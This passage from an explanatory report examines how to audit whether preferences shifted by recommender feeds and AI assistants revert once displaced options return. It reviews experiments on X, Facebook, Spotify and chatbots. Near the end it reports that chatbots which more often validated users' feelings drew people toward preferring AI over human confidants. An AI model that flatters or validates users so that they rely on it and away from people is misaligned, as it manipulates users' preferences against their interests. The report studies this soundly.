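The reader might avoid long reports because she expects them to bore her, or because they really would. A year without them could have caused either, and her choices from the menu don't distinguish between the two.

An experiment on the film site MovieLens shows how large an effect expectations alone can have. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) took the 750 unwatched films that each user seemed most likely to enjoy and randomly divided them into three sets. The site recommended films from only the first set. It also asked users what ratings they would expect to give films in the first and second sets, and how sure they were. It neither recommended films from the third set nor asked about them.

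Over six months, about 1,000 users watched 1.2% of the films in the third set. Asking users about a film, which drew their attention to it without recommending it, added 0.2 percentage points. Recommending a film added 1.8 points. When users had been unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain, moved their expected rating towards the site's prediction, and made them more likely to look up the film's details.

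Much of the extra viewing therefore seems to come from new beliefs about particular films. Aridor and colleagues did not test whether the recommendations changed users' tastes, meaning how much they enjoyed a given kind of film once they saw it.

Behaviour can suggest a change of taste that hasn't happened. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) presents a theoretical model of a consumer who doesn't fully know her own preferences and learns about them by trying things. Her evaluations can shift, and even look inconsistent, purely because she is learning. She also learns little if the features of what she tries always occur together. If every long report in the feed is about hospitals, the reader cannot tell whether the length or the subject puts her off, so the restored reports should cover a range of subjects.

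An audit could separate beliefs from tastes with two extra questions. Everyone first says how much they expect to enjoy a long report, then reads one the auditor has picked at random and rates it. If people who still have the narrow feed expect to enjoy it less than people who never used the app, but enjoy it just as much, the feed has changed their beliefs. If they also enjoy it less, the feed has probably changed their tastes. Everyone has to read a report, because volunteers would mostly be people who still like long reports.

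Aridor and colleagues' result for the films they only asked about also means that measuring a preference can change it slightly. For a reader who has not seen a long report for a year, a menu with ten of them is itself a small restoration. An auditor who wants results from several dates can avoid this by testing different members of each group on each date.

### Three groups, measured in the same week

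With a measure in hand, the auditor needs people to compare. Before anyone starts using the app, random assignment divides them into three groups:

- The never-exposed group does not use the app.
- The still-exposed group uses it throughout, with the feed that drops long reports.
- The restored group uses it for the same length of time, and then gets the long reports back.

All three groups respond to the menu in the same week, so an outside event, such as a hospital scandal that raises interest in long reporting, affects them all alike.

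The auditor analyzes people in their assigned groups, even if they ignore what they are given. Otherwise the restored group would include only those keen enough to read the reports. However, this makes the measured effect smaller when few people receive what they were assigned. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, only 18% of the users assigned to the boost received a reminder video, compared with 2% of the others. An audit with similar delivery would find little reversion, regardless of what the users wanted.

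The never-exposed group is the hardest to get, because a company that audits its existing users can no longer form one. The company can still randomise who gets the reports back. That would show how far the restoration moved people, but not what share of the original shift it reversed.

### Withdrawal, crossover and post-period designs

Behavioural researchers have long used parts of this design. In a *withdrawal design*, they observe someone without a treatment, introduce it, and then take it away, sometimes more than once. If a pupil interrupts less while the teacher awards points for quiet, and more once the points stop, the points probably caused the change. If the pupil stays quiet after the points stop, the cause is unclear, because the points may have had a lasting effect or something else may have happened in the same week. An audit has to recognise lasting effects, so it relies on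 the never-exposed group to show what the app caused.

In a *crossover trial*, each patient takes two treatments in random order, which allows precise comparisons because patients serve as their own controls. A washout period separates the treatments and should be long enough for the first drug's effects to disappear. Medical researchers treat any leftover effect as contamination, but an auditor is trying to measure it. Restoring the options acts as a washout that may or may not work. An experiment on X had a similar two-way structure, switching some users onto the algorithmic feed and others off it.

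The closest related method comes from a Google study, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), which examined whether people learn to ignore search ads. In an ordinary test, one group sees version A of a page and another sees version B, so a difference in how often they click on ads could come from the pages or from a change in the people. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added a *post-period*, in which both groups see the same page. Any difference that remains must come from what people experienced earlier.

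In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found that people became more or less inclined to click on ads depending on the quality of the ads they had already seen. Google used the results to justify halving the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

A post-period can measure the change only after the test ends, and tests typically took about three months. To follow the change as it happened, the team also showed version B to a new random set of users each day. These users and the long-term B group saw the same page that day and differed only in their past exposure to B, so the difference in their behavior measured how far the long-term group had changed. A news app could do the same by giving the narrow feed to a few new people each day and comparing their clicks with those of people who have had it for longer.

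Personalisation makes this harder to copy. Google could put both groups on the same ad settings, but two groups in the news app would see different articles even under the same ranking rules, because the app has learned different things about them. The common menu avoids this problem by acting as a one-session post-period in which everyone sees the same articles.

### The reversion ratio

Let N, E and S be the average scores of the never-exposed, still-exposed and restored groups on the same measure. The *reversion ratio* is

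R = (E − S) / (E − N)

The denominator is the shift that the app caused, and the numerator is the part of that shift that the restoration undid. If the restored group scores the same as the still-exposed group, R is 0, and if it scores the same as the never-exposed group, R is 1. R is negative if restoration moves people further from the never-exposed group's score, and greater than 1 if it moves them past that score.

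As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each group has 400 people and that the menu gives everyone a score for interest in long reporting from 0 to 100. The never-exposed group averages 40, the still-exposed group 28 and the restored group 34. Then

R = (28 − 34) / (28 − 40) = (−6) / (−12) = 0.5

The app cost 12 points of interest, and the restoration brought back half of them.

To see how precise this is, suppose that individual scores have a standard deviation of 30. Each group's average then has a standard error of 30/√400 = 1.5 points. Calling that s, the standard error of the ratio is approximately

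SE(R) ≈ s × √[(1 − R)² + 1 + R²] / |E − N|

which is 1.5 × √1.5 / 12, or about 0.15. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.5, so it runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. Even with 1,200 people and a sizeable shift, the auditor can rule out no reversion and full reversion, but little in between.

The auditor still has to subtract the effect of promoting the long reports. If the same promotion raises scores by 3 points among comparable people who never lost the reports, then 3 of the 6 recovered points may be due to the promotion. Subtracting them gives a restored score of 31 and an R of 0.25. This assumes that the promotion works equally well on both groups, which an auditor can't easily check.

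### A real three-group experiment

Nobody seems to have computed this ratio for a recommender, but an experiment on household electricity has the three groups needed to compute it. Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, studied letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save energy. The experiment covered 234,000 households at three sites. Some never received the letters. The others received them for about two years, after which a randomly chosen group stopped receiving them and the rest continued.

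At the first site, after some households stopped receiving letters, those still receiving them used 0.93 kilowatt-hours a day less than households that had never received any. Those whose letters had stopped used 0.59 less, so R = (0.93 − 0.59)/0.93, or about 0.36. At the other two sites, R is 0.33 and 0.38. About a third of the effect seems to have disappeared after the letters stopped, while the rest remained. These figures don't show how far preferences for news would revert, because electricity use is not a taste, and people who have bought an efficient fridge will keep saving electricity whether or not they still want to.

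They do expose a problem with the ratio. At the second site, the households whose letters stopped saved 0.64 kilowatt-hours a day beforehand and 0.58 afterwards, a drop of only 8%. R is still 0.33, mostly because it compares them with the households that kept getting letters, and those households went on to save more.

The news app could produce the same pattern. If readers with the narrow feed keep losing interest during the two months of restoration, R will be above zero even if the restored readers have only stopped losing interest. To check for this, the auditor can test some still-exposed people just before the restoration begins. If the restored group later scores above that starting point, after allowing for any change in the never-exposed group, its preference has moved back.

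### When the original shift is small

R divides by the original shift, so it becomes unreliable when that shift is small. The intervals below are for the same invented audit, with 400 people per group and half of the shift recovered each time. They come from Fieller's method, a standard technique for ratios that keeps every value of R consistent with the data.

| Original shift | Points recovered | R | 95% interval for R |
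| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 points | 6 | 0.5 | 0.18 to 0.82 |
| 8 points | 4 | 0.5 | −0.03 to 1.03 |
| 6 points | 3 | 0.5 | −0.33 to 1.33 |
| 4 points | 2 | 0.5 | No limits |

In the last row, the data do not rule out that the app caused no shift, so the share of the shift that reverted could be any number. The estimate also becomes erratic. If the true shift is 4 points, about 8% of audits of this size would produce an estimate below 1 point, and some of those estimates would be in the wrong direction. A measured shift of 1 point and a measured recovery of 2 points would give an R of 2, as if people had reverted twice as far as they had shifted.

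Larger groups improve precision, but slowly. If the shift is 4 points, a third of the shift in the first row, the auditor needs nine times as many people, or 3,600 in each group, to get the same precision. It therefore makes sense to check first whether the app changed anything, and to divide only if it clearly did. Either way, the results should include the two differences in points.

If the auditor tests 20 kinds of article and computes R only for those with the biggest measured shifts, some of those shifts will be large by chance, which biases R. Chance error in the still-exposed group inflates the numerator and denominator by the same amount, which pushes R towards 1. Chance error in the never-exposed group inflates only the denominator, which pushes R towards 0. With groups of equal size, the two errors together pull R towards one half. The auditor can avoid this bias by choosing the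 kinds of article with one part of the sample and computing R with another.

### When to measure

Reversion takes time, so a value of R means little without a date. Hohnhold and colleagues found that users' willingness to click on ads approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve, changing quickly at first and then more slowly. If readers return to long reports in the same way, then

R(t) = R∞ × (1 − e^(−t/T))

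where R∞ is the share of the shift that eventually disappears, t is the time since restoration and T sets the pace. Suppose that R∞ is 0.8 and T is eight weeks. The auditor would find an R of about 0.31 after four weeks, 0.51 after eight and 0.76 after 24. A result of 0.5 after two months could therefore mean that half of the shift is permanent, or that the readers are still on their way back. Measurements on at least three dates would help to tell these apart.

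Early results can also be too high. The notice that long reports are back may attract people who lose interest again after a week, and the smooth curve above cannot capture this temporary rise.

How far a preference reverts also depends on how long the original exposure lasted. In Allcott and Rogers's experiment, households cut their electricity use within days of each of the first few letters, then slipped back at a pace that could have wiped out the savings within months. When the letters stopped after two years, the savings faded by only 10% to 20% a year. Allcott and Rogers suggest that the households had built up habits or bought more efficient equipment. An audit that narrows a feed for three weeks, restores it and finds complete reversion therefore shows little about readers who have lived with a narrow feed for years.

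### People who leave

People drop out of long experiments, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. If restoration drives away the people on whom it fails, it looks more successful than it is. In the invented audit, suppose that 40 of the 400 people in the restored group found the long reports so tiresome that they deleted the app, and that they would have scored 10 on average. The true average of the group is 34, but the 360 who remain average 36.7, so leaving out the dropouts raises R from 0.5 to 0.72.

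Groups with equal drop-out rates can still end up with different kinds of people, because one might lose its bored readers and another its busiest. Between 20% and 26% of Allcott and Rogers's households moved during the study, at similar rates in each group, and excluding them barely changed the results. But a letter about electricity is unlikely to make anyone move, whereas a change to a feed can easily make someone quit an app.

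Aridor and colleagues used a design that was less vulnerable to dropout. Their experiment compared different films for the same person, so each of the 290 formal withdrawals during the six months removed films from all three sets at once. An auditor could use a similar design by restoring some kinds of article and not others for each reader, provided that regaining one kind doesn't change the reader's interest in the rest.

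Where the groups consist of different people, the best remedy is to email the menu to everyone, including those who have deleted the app. The auditor can then calculate the lowest and highest values R could take given the people who still don't answer. If all 40 missing people, a tenth of the restored group, had scored 0, the group would average 33 and R would be 0.42. If they had all scored 100, the average would be 43 and R would be 1.25. Sampling error would widen this range.

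## What feed experiments show about reversion

Researchers have run several large experiments in which they took something away from feed users, or gave it back, and then measured what people thought or did. None of them has all three groups needed to calculate a reversion ratio. Most also measured political opinions, whereas an audit would measure appetite for the restored content. They are still the best available evidence on what happens when a platform's algorithm stops choosing what people see. The most informative one took place on X.

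### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X offered its users two feeds. In the default "For you" tab, an algorithm picked and ordered posts, including some from accounts the user did not follow. The "Following" tab showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. Because anyone could switch between the tabs, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could run the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without the company's help.

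The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023 and asked which feed each person already used. They then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, regardless of which one they had used before. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to the assigned feed for about seven weeks and answering a second survey. Of the 6,043 people who started, 4,965 finished, and 85% of those said they had kept to the feed always or most of the time.

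At the start, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. In each group, some participants kept their feed and others switched, so the study is in effect two experiments, one on turning the algorithm on and one on turning it off.

Switching the algorithm on moved people to the right. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, they ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than people who stayed on the chronological feed. They gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime, were more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and held more pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine.

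Switching it off moved the index by only 0.02 standard deviations, a change that was not significant and was, if anything, in the conservative direction. This half of the experiment had more than 3,700 participants, so the estimate is fairly precise. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, so the experiment would have detected a return to the left as large as the shift to the right.

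Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes are too rigid to change in a few weeks.

The raw averages show the pattern:

| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
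| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The people who stayed on the chronological feed differ from the other three groups, which look much alike. People had picked their own starting feeds, and only switching was randomized within each half of the table, so a comparison across the two halves may partly reflect what kind of person picks which feed. The similarity among the three groups therefore does not establish that seven weeks of the algorithm brought people to where its regular users already were, or that seven weeks without it left the regular users there.

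### The news came back and opinions stayed put

To see what the algorithm was leaving out, Gauthier and colleagues paid participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in their chronological and algorithmic feeds. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11% in the algorithmic ones. The share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%, and the share from entertainment accounts rose from 42% to 52%. An auditor could use the same method as a first step, since it compares what the same person would see with and without the algorithm.

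Switching the algorithm off therefore restored an option for regular users of the algorithmic feed. Among the 599 people who ran the extension at the end, those who had switched the algorithm off had 0.50 standard deviations more posts from liberal news outlets in their feeds, and 0.28 more from conservative outlets. These posts appeared near the top of the feed, so users got more than the access alone that the students in Beijing mostly ignored. Their political opinions did not change during the seven weeks they had the news back.

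That doesn't prove that their opinions had become fixed, because the returning posts came from outlets on both sides and it is unclear which way they should have moved anyone. The feed also kept most of its political tilt after the switch. Conservative content had risen by 0.35 standard deviations for people who turned the algorithm on, but it did not change significantly for people who turned it off. Although these figures come from a small sample, they suggest that turning the algorithm off brought back the news but not the earlier political mix.

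Switching to the chronological feed also changed more than the news people saw. The average post in the algorithmic feed had about 13,000 likes, against 2,800 in the chronological one, so people who switched lost many viral posts when they regained the news. If their opinions had shifted, researchers couldn't have told which change was responsible.

An audit on behalf of the news reader would instead test whether people's appetite for news had shrunk and then recovered. The closest measure from X is whether people follow news outlets. Neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off affected this, so there was no shift to revert. The measure is weak, though, because unfollowing takes effort, and someone who has lost all interest in a newspaper can go on following it for years.

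### Accounts that people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm's influence persists after it is switched off because of the accounts people started following while using it. The evidence is better for some steps of this argument than for others.

The extension recorded the algorithm showing people more posts from activists, and some people then followed those activists. Among participants who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative accounts, and the increase was clearest for conservative activists. The researchers found no such increase for liberal accounts or news outlets. Because participants were randomly assigned, there is strong evidence that the algorithm caused the increase in conservative follows.

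The new accounts then change the chronological feed as well. The extension saved both feeds, so the researchers could examine the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks in the algorithmic one. Those feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, and 28% more from conservative activists. No such gap existed before the experiment. If these people had gone back to the chronological feed, they would still have seen the activists' posts.

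However, the researchers did not observe anyone going back. Their evidence that people keep the accounts comes from regular users of the algorithm, whose follow lists did not change significantly when they switched it off. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) also suggests that people keep the accounts they follow. In its field experiment, nudges failed to change the follow networks of people who followed misinformation.

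The last step is that the retained accounts hold people's opinions in place. The X experiment did not test this directly, because nobody randomly varied the follow lists. The best support comes from *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), which reports an experiment during the 2024 US elections. Researchers used quizzes with rewards to get young adults to follow progressive-minded video creators, and the participants' policy attitudes moved to the left. Followed accounts can therefore change opinions, at least when people are rewarded for paying attention.

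Only about 12% of the people who switched the algorithm on followed any conservative account by the end. If follow lists explain all of the persistence, much of the lasting change in opinion should have occurred among that minority, but the published averages don't show whether it did. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a release from the researchers' own institution, the University of St. Gallen, states that the accounts people kept following explain the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The paper says only that they help to explain it.

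The same thing could easily happen in the news app. Suppose the reader signed up for alerts from a celebrity column during the year her feed was narrow. Restoring the long reports would not cancel the alerts, and the auditor might mistake their effect on her reading for a settled preference. An auditor should therefore record what people have accumulated under the system, such as follows, subscriptions and group memberships. A more ambitious audit could also offer a random half of the restored group their old list back. If only that half reverted, the accumulated accounts would be the likely cause.

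### Why the two effects do not make a reversion ratio

Dividing the effect of switching the algorithm off by the effect of switching it on does not give a valid reversion ratio, because the two effects apply to different people. Switching the algorithm on moved opinions by 0.12, and switching it off moved them back by −0.02. Dividing these figures would give a ratio of about −0.14, which would mean no reversion at all.

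Nobody knows how much the algorithm originally shifted its regular users, because they had been using it before the study began, perhaps for years, and no comparable group had gone without it. For the chronological users, the shift is known, but nobody measured whether it reversed.

The chronological users were slightly older than the others, more likely to have a degree (63% against 56%), and more likely to use X for hard news (73% against 68%). To adjust for these observed differences, Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other, and got the same results. They also predicted each person's starting feed from background characteristics, and this prediction did not explain who responded to a switch.

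The paper acknowledges that the two groups may differ in ways nobody measured. Users had to choose the chronological feed deliberately, so those who had it may care more about controlling what they see. If such people react strongly to a change in their feed, while people who accept the default hardly react to anything, the algorithm might never have shifted its regular users. Switching it off would then have no effect to undo, and the survey results would be the same even though nothing had persisted.

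The people who stayed on the chronological feed can't be treated as never exposed to the algorithm. They used X several times a month or more, and the algorithm was the default, so many of them had probably tried it.

A third group would fix most of this. The researchers could switch a random two-thirds of chronological users to the algorithm for seven weeks, then return half of those to the chronological feed for another seven. The experiment would have to be large, because with 600 people in each group (about what Gauthier and colleagues had on the chronological side) and an effect of the size they found, a ratio of 0.5 would have an interval from roughly −0.1 to 1.1. The experiment would also have to last longer, because seven weeks is short compared with the time most users have spent with an algorithm. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards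 more conservative political positions* (2026), the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán noted that nobody knows whether the effect lasts, grows or fades in the long run.

### Three months of chronological Facebook and Instagram

Before the X experiment, the main evidence on switching off a feed algorithm came from a study of Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced consenting users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led the study, which appeared in *Science* in 2023.

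The change to people's feeds was large, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), a release from one of the research centres behind the project. On Facebook, people saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. These restored options matter most for an audit, since theorists of the "filter bubble" worry that ranking hides this kind of content. But people also saw 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, while posts with uncivil content fell by 43%. Going by the figures in the release, daily use of the platforms was about a fifth lower than in the group that kept the algorithm.

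Participants' attitudes did not measurably change. The surveys covered issue polarization, affective polarization and political knowledge, among other things. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said they did not know why. They suggested that three months might be too short, that the platforms had been around too long, or that people get their information from many other places.

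The null result is consistent with two opposite explanations. Facebook's algorithm may never have shifted these attitudes, leaving nothing to revert, or it may have shifted them long before the study, and three months of chronological posts did not bring them back. The study compared only a still-exposed group with a restored one, so its results can't show which explanation is right. The X experiment makes the second more plausible than it was in 2023, because it shows that an algorithm can shift opinions and that switching it off afterward can produce no apparent change. It doesn't establish that the same happened on Facebook, which uses a different algorithm.

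Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed internal documents in 2021, gave an early version of the persistence argument. In an interview reported by Stars and Stripes (2023), she objected that thousands of users had joined huge groups before the experiment began, and that posts from those groups would also have filled a chronological feed. The groups would have had the same effect as the activist accounts on X.

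Haugen also pointed out that Meta was running emergency election measures at the time. The University of Technology Sydney article *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) counts 63 of them from around early November 2020. It cites a re-analysis of one of the project's experiments that estimated the measures cut the share of untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by around 24%. The comparison group was therefore not using the normal Facebook feed for part of the study. In an audit, the still-exposed group has to keep the feed that the auditor wants to test. If the platform cleans up that feed partway through, any restoration will look weaker or stronger than it is.

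The timing of a test may also matter because the effect of changing a feed can vary from month to month. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to a chronological feed for each month, counting someone as a follower of an account if they had retweeted it in the previous month. The switch lowered engagement on average, which agrees with the experiments on X and Meta's platforms, but raised it in about a third of the months. Results from a real feed might vary less, but an auditor who tests in only one season could still get a result that a test in another season would contradict.

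### Taking the whole platform away

Deactivation experiments go further than switching people to a chronological feed, because closing an account also cuts people off from everything they follow. The account eventually becomes available again, so researchers can see whether people return to it.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for one week, so that everyone had some experience of leaving and being paid for it.

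The effects on polarization, the perceived legitimacy of the election and turnout were all close to zero. People without Facebook scored about 0.1 standard deviations lower on knowledge of recent news. Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mostly because people posted and signed petitions less. Leaving Facebook may also have reduced votes for Trump, but this result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

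Gauthier and colleagues see support for their mechanism here. If followed accounts carry an algorithm's influence, removing those accounts should change opinions where removing the algorithm alone does not. They point to the possible effect on Trump's vote and to a smaller deactivation experiment before the 2018 midterm elections, which reduced polarization on political issues. This support is thin, because in 2020, with a sample more than ten times as large, the effect on issue polarization was so close to zero that the researchers could rule out a change of 0.04 standard deviations or more. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people get so much political information from other sources during a presidential election that a platform's contribution makes little difference.

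The period after the accounts reopened is closer to an audit. Meta reactivated them on November 4, the day after the election, and people could then use the platforms as before. Over the weeks until the end of December, the group that had been away longer still spent 23% less time on Facebook and 15% less on Instagram than the comparison group. The comparison group had also taken a week off, so the gap from people who never left could be larger. The 2018 experiment also found lower use afterwards.

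In this case the foreclosed option was the platform itself. Six weeks without it reduced people's demand for it, and demand was still lower almost two months after access was fully restored, even though everyone knew the platform was back. People may have lost the habit of opening the app, found other uses for their time, or decided they were better off without it. Trust in political information from Facebook fell slightly among those who had left it, which hints at some reassessment. The result gives reason to doubt that low uptake a few weeks after an option is restored shows that the system never suppressed a preference.

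### Changing part of a feed

Newer experiments alter only specific kinds of content in the feed, which makes it easier to say what caused a change. Most of them remove content, though, which corresponds to closing an option.

The Meta project included several experiments that removed content from people's feeds. In one, researchers took reshared posts out of people's Facebook feeds for three months. The proportion of political news fell by more than half and people knew less about the news, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* describes another experiment, which cut the content people saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70%. It also had no measurable effect on attitudes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content, though the paper notes that the cut amounted to only about three of every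 250 posts a day on Facebook. The reshares experiment would have been a good first half of an audit, because it reduced the news a random group saw and found that they knew less as a result. The second half would return the reshared posts to some of those people and test whether their knowledge and interest recovered.

Feelings towards the other party (affective polarization) barely moved in the whole-feed experiments, but they can respond to a narrower change. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, researchers used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds. This measurably changed how people felt about the opposing party within days, according to *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*, a Scimex release about the study. Switching to a chronological feed might have had little effect because it changes many things at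 once, in directions that cancel out, or because it changes exposure to hostile posts too little.

Of these studies, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) comes closest to a deliberate restoration, because one of its algorithms adds content. The study enrolled 9,386 social media users in the United States between July and October 2024 and assigned each to an unaltered feed or to one of five re-ranking algorithms. One algorithm, Add News, inserts news into people's feeds to increase what they know. The researchers recorded what participants saw, what they did on the platform and how they answered several waves of surveys, which is most of what an auditor would want to measure. But Add News gives everyone assigned to it more news, whether or not they had lost any. An audit would first identify the people whose feeds had dropped the news and then compare their responses with those of others.

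### After the recommendations stop

Outside politics, a few experiments have followed what people consume once a recommender stops promoting it. The largest, reported in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020), involved about 850,000 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, the app's home page showed all of them a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try". About half, chosen at random, saw podcasts that a model had picked based on their music listening, and the rest saw those most popular among people of their age, gender and country.

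Personalized recommendations increased the number of podcasts people played by 29%. Among people who played any podcasts, those who got the recommendations spread their listening about 12% less evenly over subjects such as comedy, news and sport, on the researchers' measure. Some of the change appeared in parts of the app that the experiment hadn't altered, such as the search page, so people seemed to be looking for different things on their own.

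Holtz and colleagues then tracked the same users for 11 more weeks. The differences between the groups shrank quickly, and some disappeared. This happened both for podcasts on the home page and for those people found through search or their own library. The researchers conclude that listeners go back to the habits they would otherwise have had, and that a company can correct course if personalised recommendations have undesirable effects.

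This is the clearest case of reversion in these experiments, but the exposure was very light. Two weeks of suggestions got some people to try a podcast, which doesn't make them regular listeners. No group kept the personal picks for the full 11 weeks, so the effect might have faded as the novelty wore off even if the shelf had stayed. Spotify also varied how prominently it showed podcasts on the home page in the following months, which could have hidden a lasting difference in interest.

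On a video platform, by contrast, engagement stayed higher for weeks after the bedtime reminders that Luo and colleagues analysed. This may be because the video recommender kept learning from people's reactions, whereas Spotify chose the ten podcasts in advance and did not update them.

If that explanation is right, how long an effect lasts depends partly on what the recommender has stored about its users. Neither team gave its users a common menu of options outside the app, which could have distinguished the effect of stored data from a change in the users themselves.

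## What experiments with AI assistants show about reversion

Researchers who study AI assistants usually ask people directly whom or what they would choose next, so the answers don't pass through a ranked feed that is still learning from old clicks. The option at stake is also different, because most of the relevant experiments concern options the assistant displaces, usually other people, though an assistant can also silently leave things out of its answers. For example, somebody who tells a chatbot about a bad week could have told a friend, who is as available as before.

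No published experiment appears to have let an assistant change people's preferences, restored the options it had displaced, and then checked whether their original preferences returned. The closest any experiment has come to restoring those options is a five-minute conversation.

### People who asked for an AI and got a human

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran two near-identical experiments with adults in the United States. Each participant recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. About two-thirds preferred the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to an AI or a human listener, regardless of preference, and told them which one they would be talking to. They talked by text for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude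 Opus 4.6 in the other. The human listeners had the same instructions as the models, to be supportive and empathetic.

Afterwards, participants said whether they would choose an AI or a human stranger the next time they had a significant emotional experience. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

The most relevant group for an audit is the 258 people who had asked for an AI and got a human, because they had exposure to the option they had turned down as well as access to it. They were more likely to choose a human for next time than the 358 people who had asked for an AI and got one. The paper reports this difference as a regression coefficient. Its coefficients and overall percentages suggest that roughly a third of the 258 chose a human, compared with about one in ten of the 358.

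Corrected beliefs about being judged probably account for much of the change. Before the conversation, people who wanted an AI expected a human to be more judgmental than an AI by almost two points on a seven-point scale. Participants who then talked to a human found their partner about 1.2 points less judgmental than they had expected, while their view of how much emotional support a human gives barely changed.

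The 258 enjoyed their conversations about a point less, on the same kind of scale, than the people who had asked for an AI and got one, and they were also less satisfied. An auditor who judged by satisfaction would have recorded a failed restoration, even though more of the 258 now wanted to talk to a human.

It is hard to call this reversion, though, because the same thing happened in the other direction. People who had asked for a human but got an AI became more likely to choose an AI after five minutes with it, and the effect was nearly as strong. No one knows why the 258 preferred an AI in the first place, either. If using chatbots had turned them away from people, then some of them were starting to revert. If they had always found it awkward to confide in strangers, the experiment gave some of them a new preference, much as the newsletters and quizzes in Beijing did for students who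 had never read foreign news.

Shi and colleagues note that the human partner was a stranger, and that a friend or a therapist might have had a different effect. Right after the chat, they asked participants which partner they would choose next time, so the answers may reflect what was freshest in people's minds. They also wonder whether some participants answered strategically, naming one partner in the hope of getting the other. Conversations with humans were harder to arrange. The researchers excluded about 23% of participants assigned to a human, mostly for dropouts, technical trouble or very short chats, compared with 11% of those assigned to an AI. They report that including everyone who had a conversation did not substantially change the results.

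### A month of daily conversations with ChatGPT

The same paper reports a longer experiment, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Fang, Liu and colleagues' *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) had already reported the trial's effects on well-being, and Shi and colleagues analysed preferences.

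The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. Each day, one group received a personal topic to discuss, another received a non-personal topic, and the third could talk about anything. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could tick a chatbot, a human, or both, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Conversation topic | Would choose AI, day 1 | Would choose AI, day 28 | Would choose a human, day 1 | Would choose a human, day 28 |
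| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

After adjusting for people's initial preferences, the odds of choosing an AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and a little over twice as high in the open-ended group. Only the personal group had a clearly larger fall in choosing a human than the non-personal group. The open-ended group had higher odds of choosing an AI even though the researchers' classifier put just 10% of its conversations under emotional support, against 43% in the personal group. Apparently, a few such conversations are enough for people to start seeing a chatbot as somewhere to bring a problem.

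People whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to prefer an AI afterwards, even within the same topic group. The amount of validation was not randomised, so people who were already warming to the chatbot may have confided in it more and received more validation as a result.

For an audit, this is good evidence of an induced preference shift because it includes measurements before and after, a question asked outside the product, and random assignment. It lacks a group that didn't use AI. The non-personal group is a reasonable control for measuring the effect of topics, but any change from using ChatGPT every day, whatever the subject, would affect all three groups and so would not show up in the comparison. The researchers also excluded more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mainly for missed tasks and surveys. If people who disliked confiding in a chatbot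 were more likely to give up, the percentages overstate the shift.

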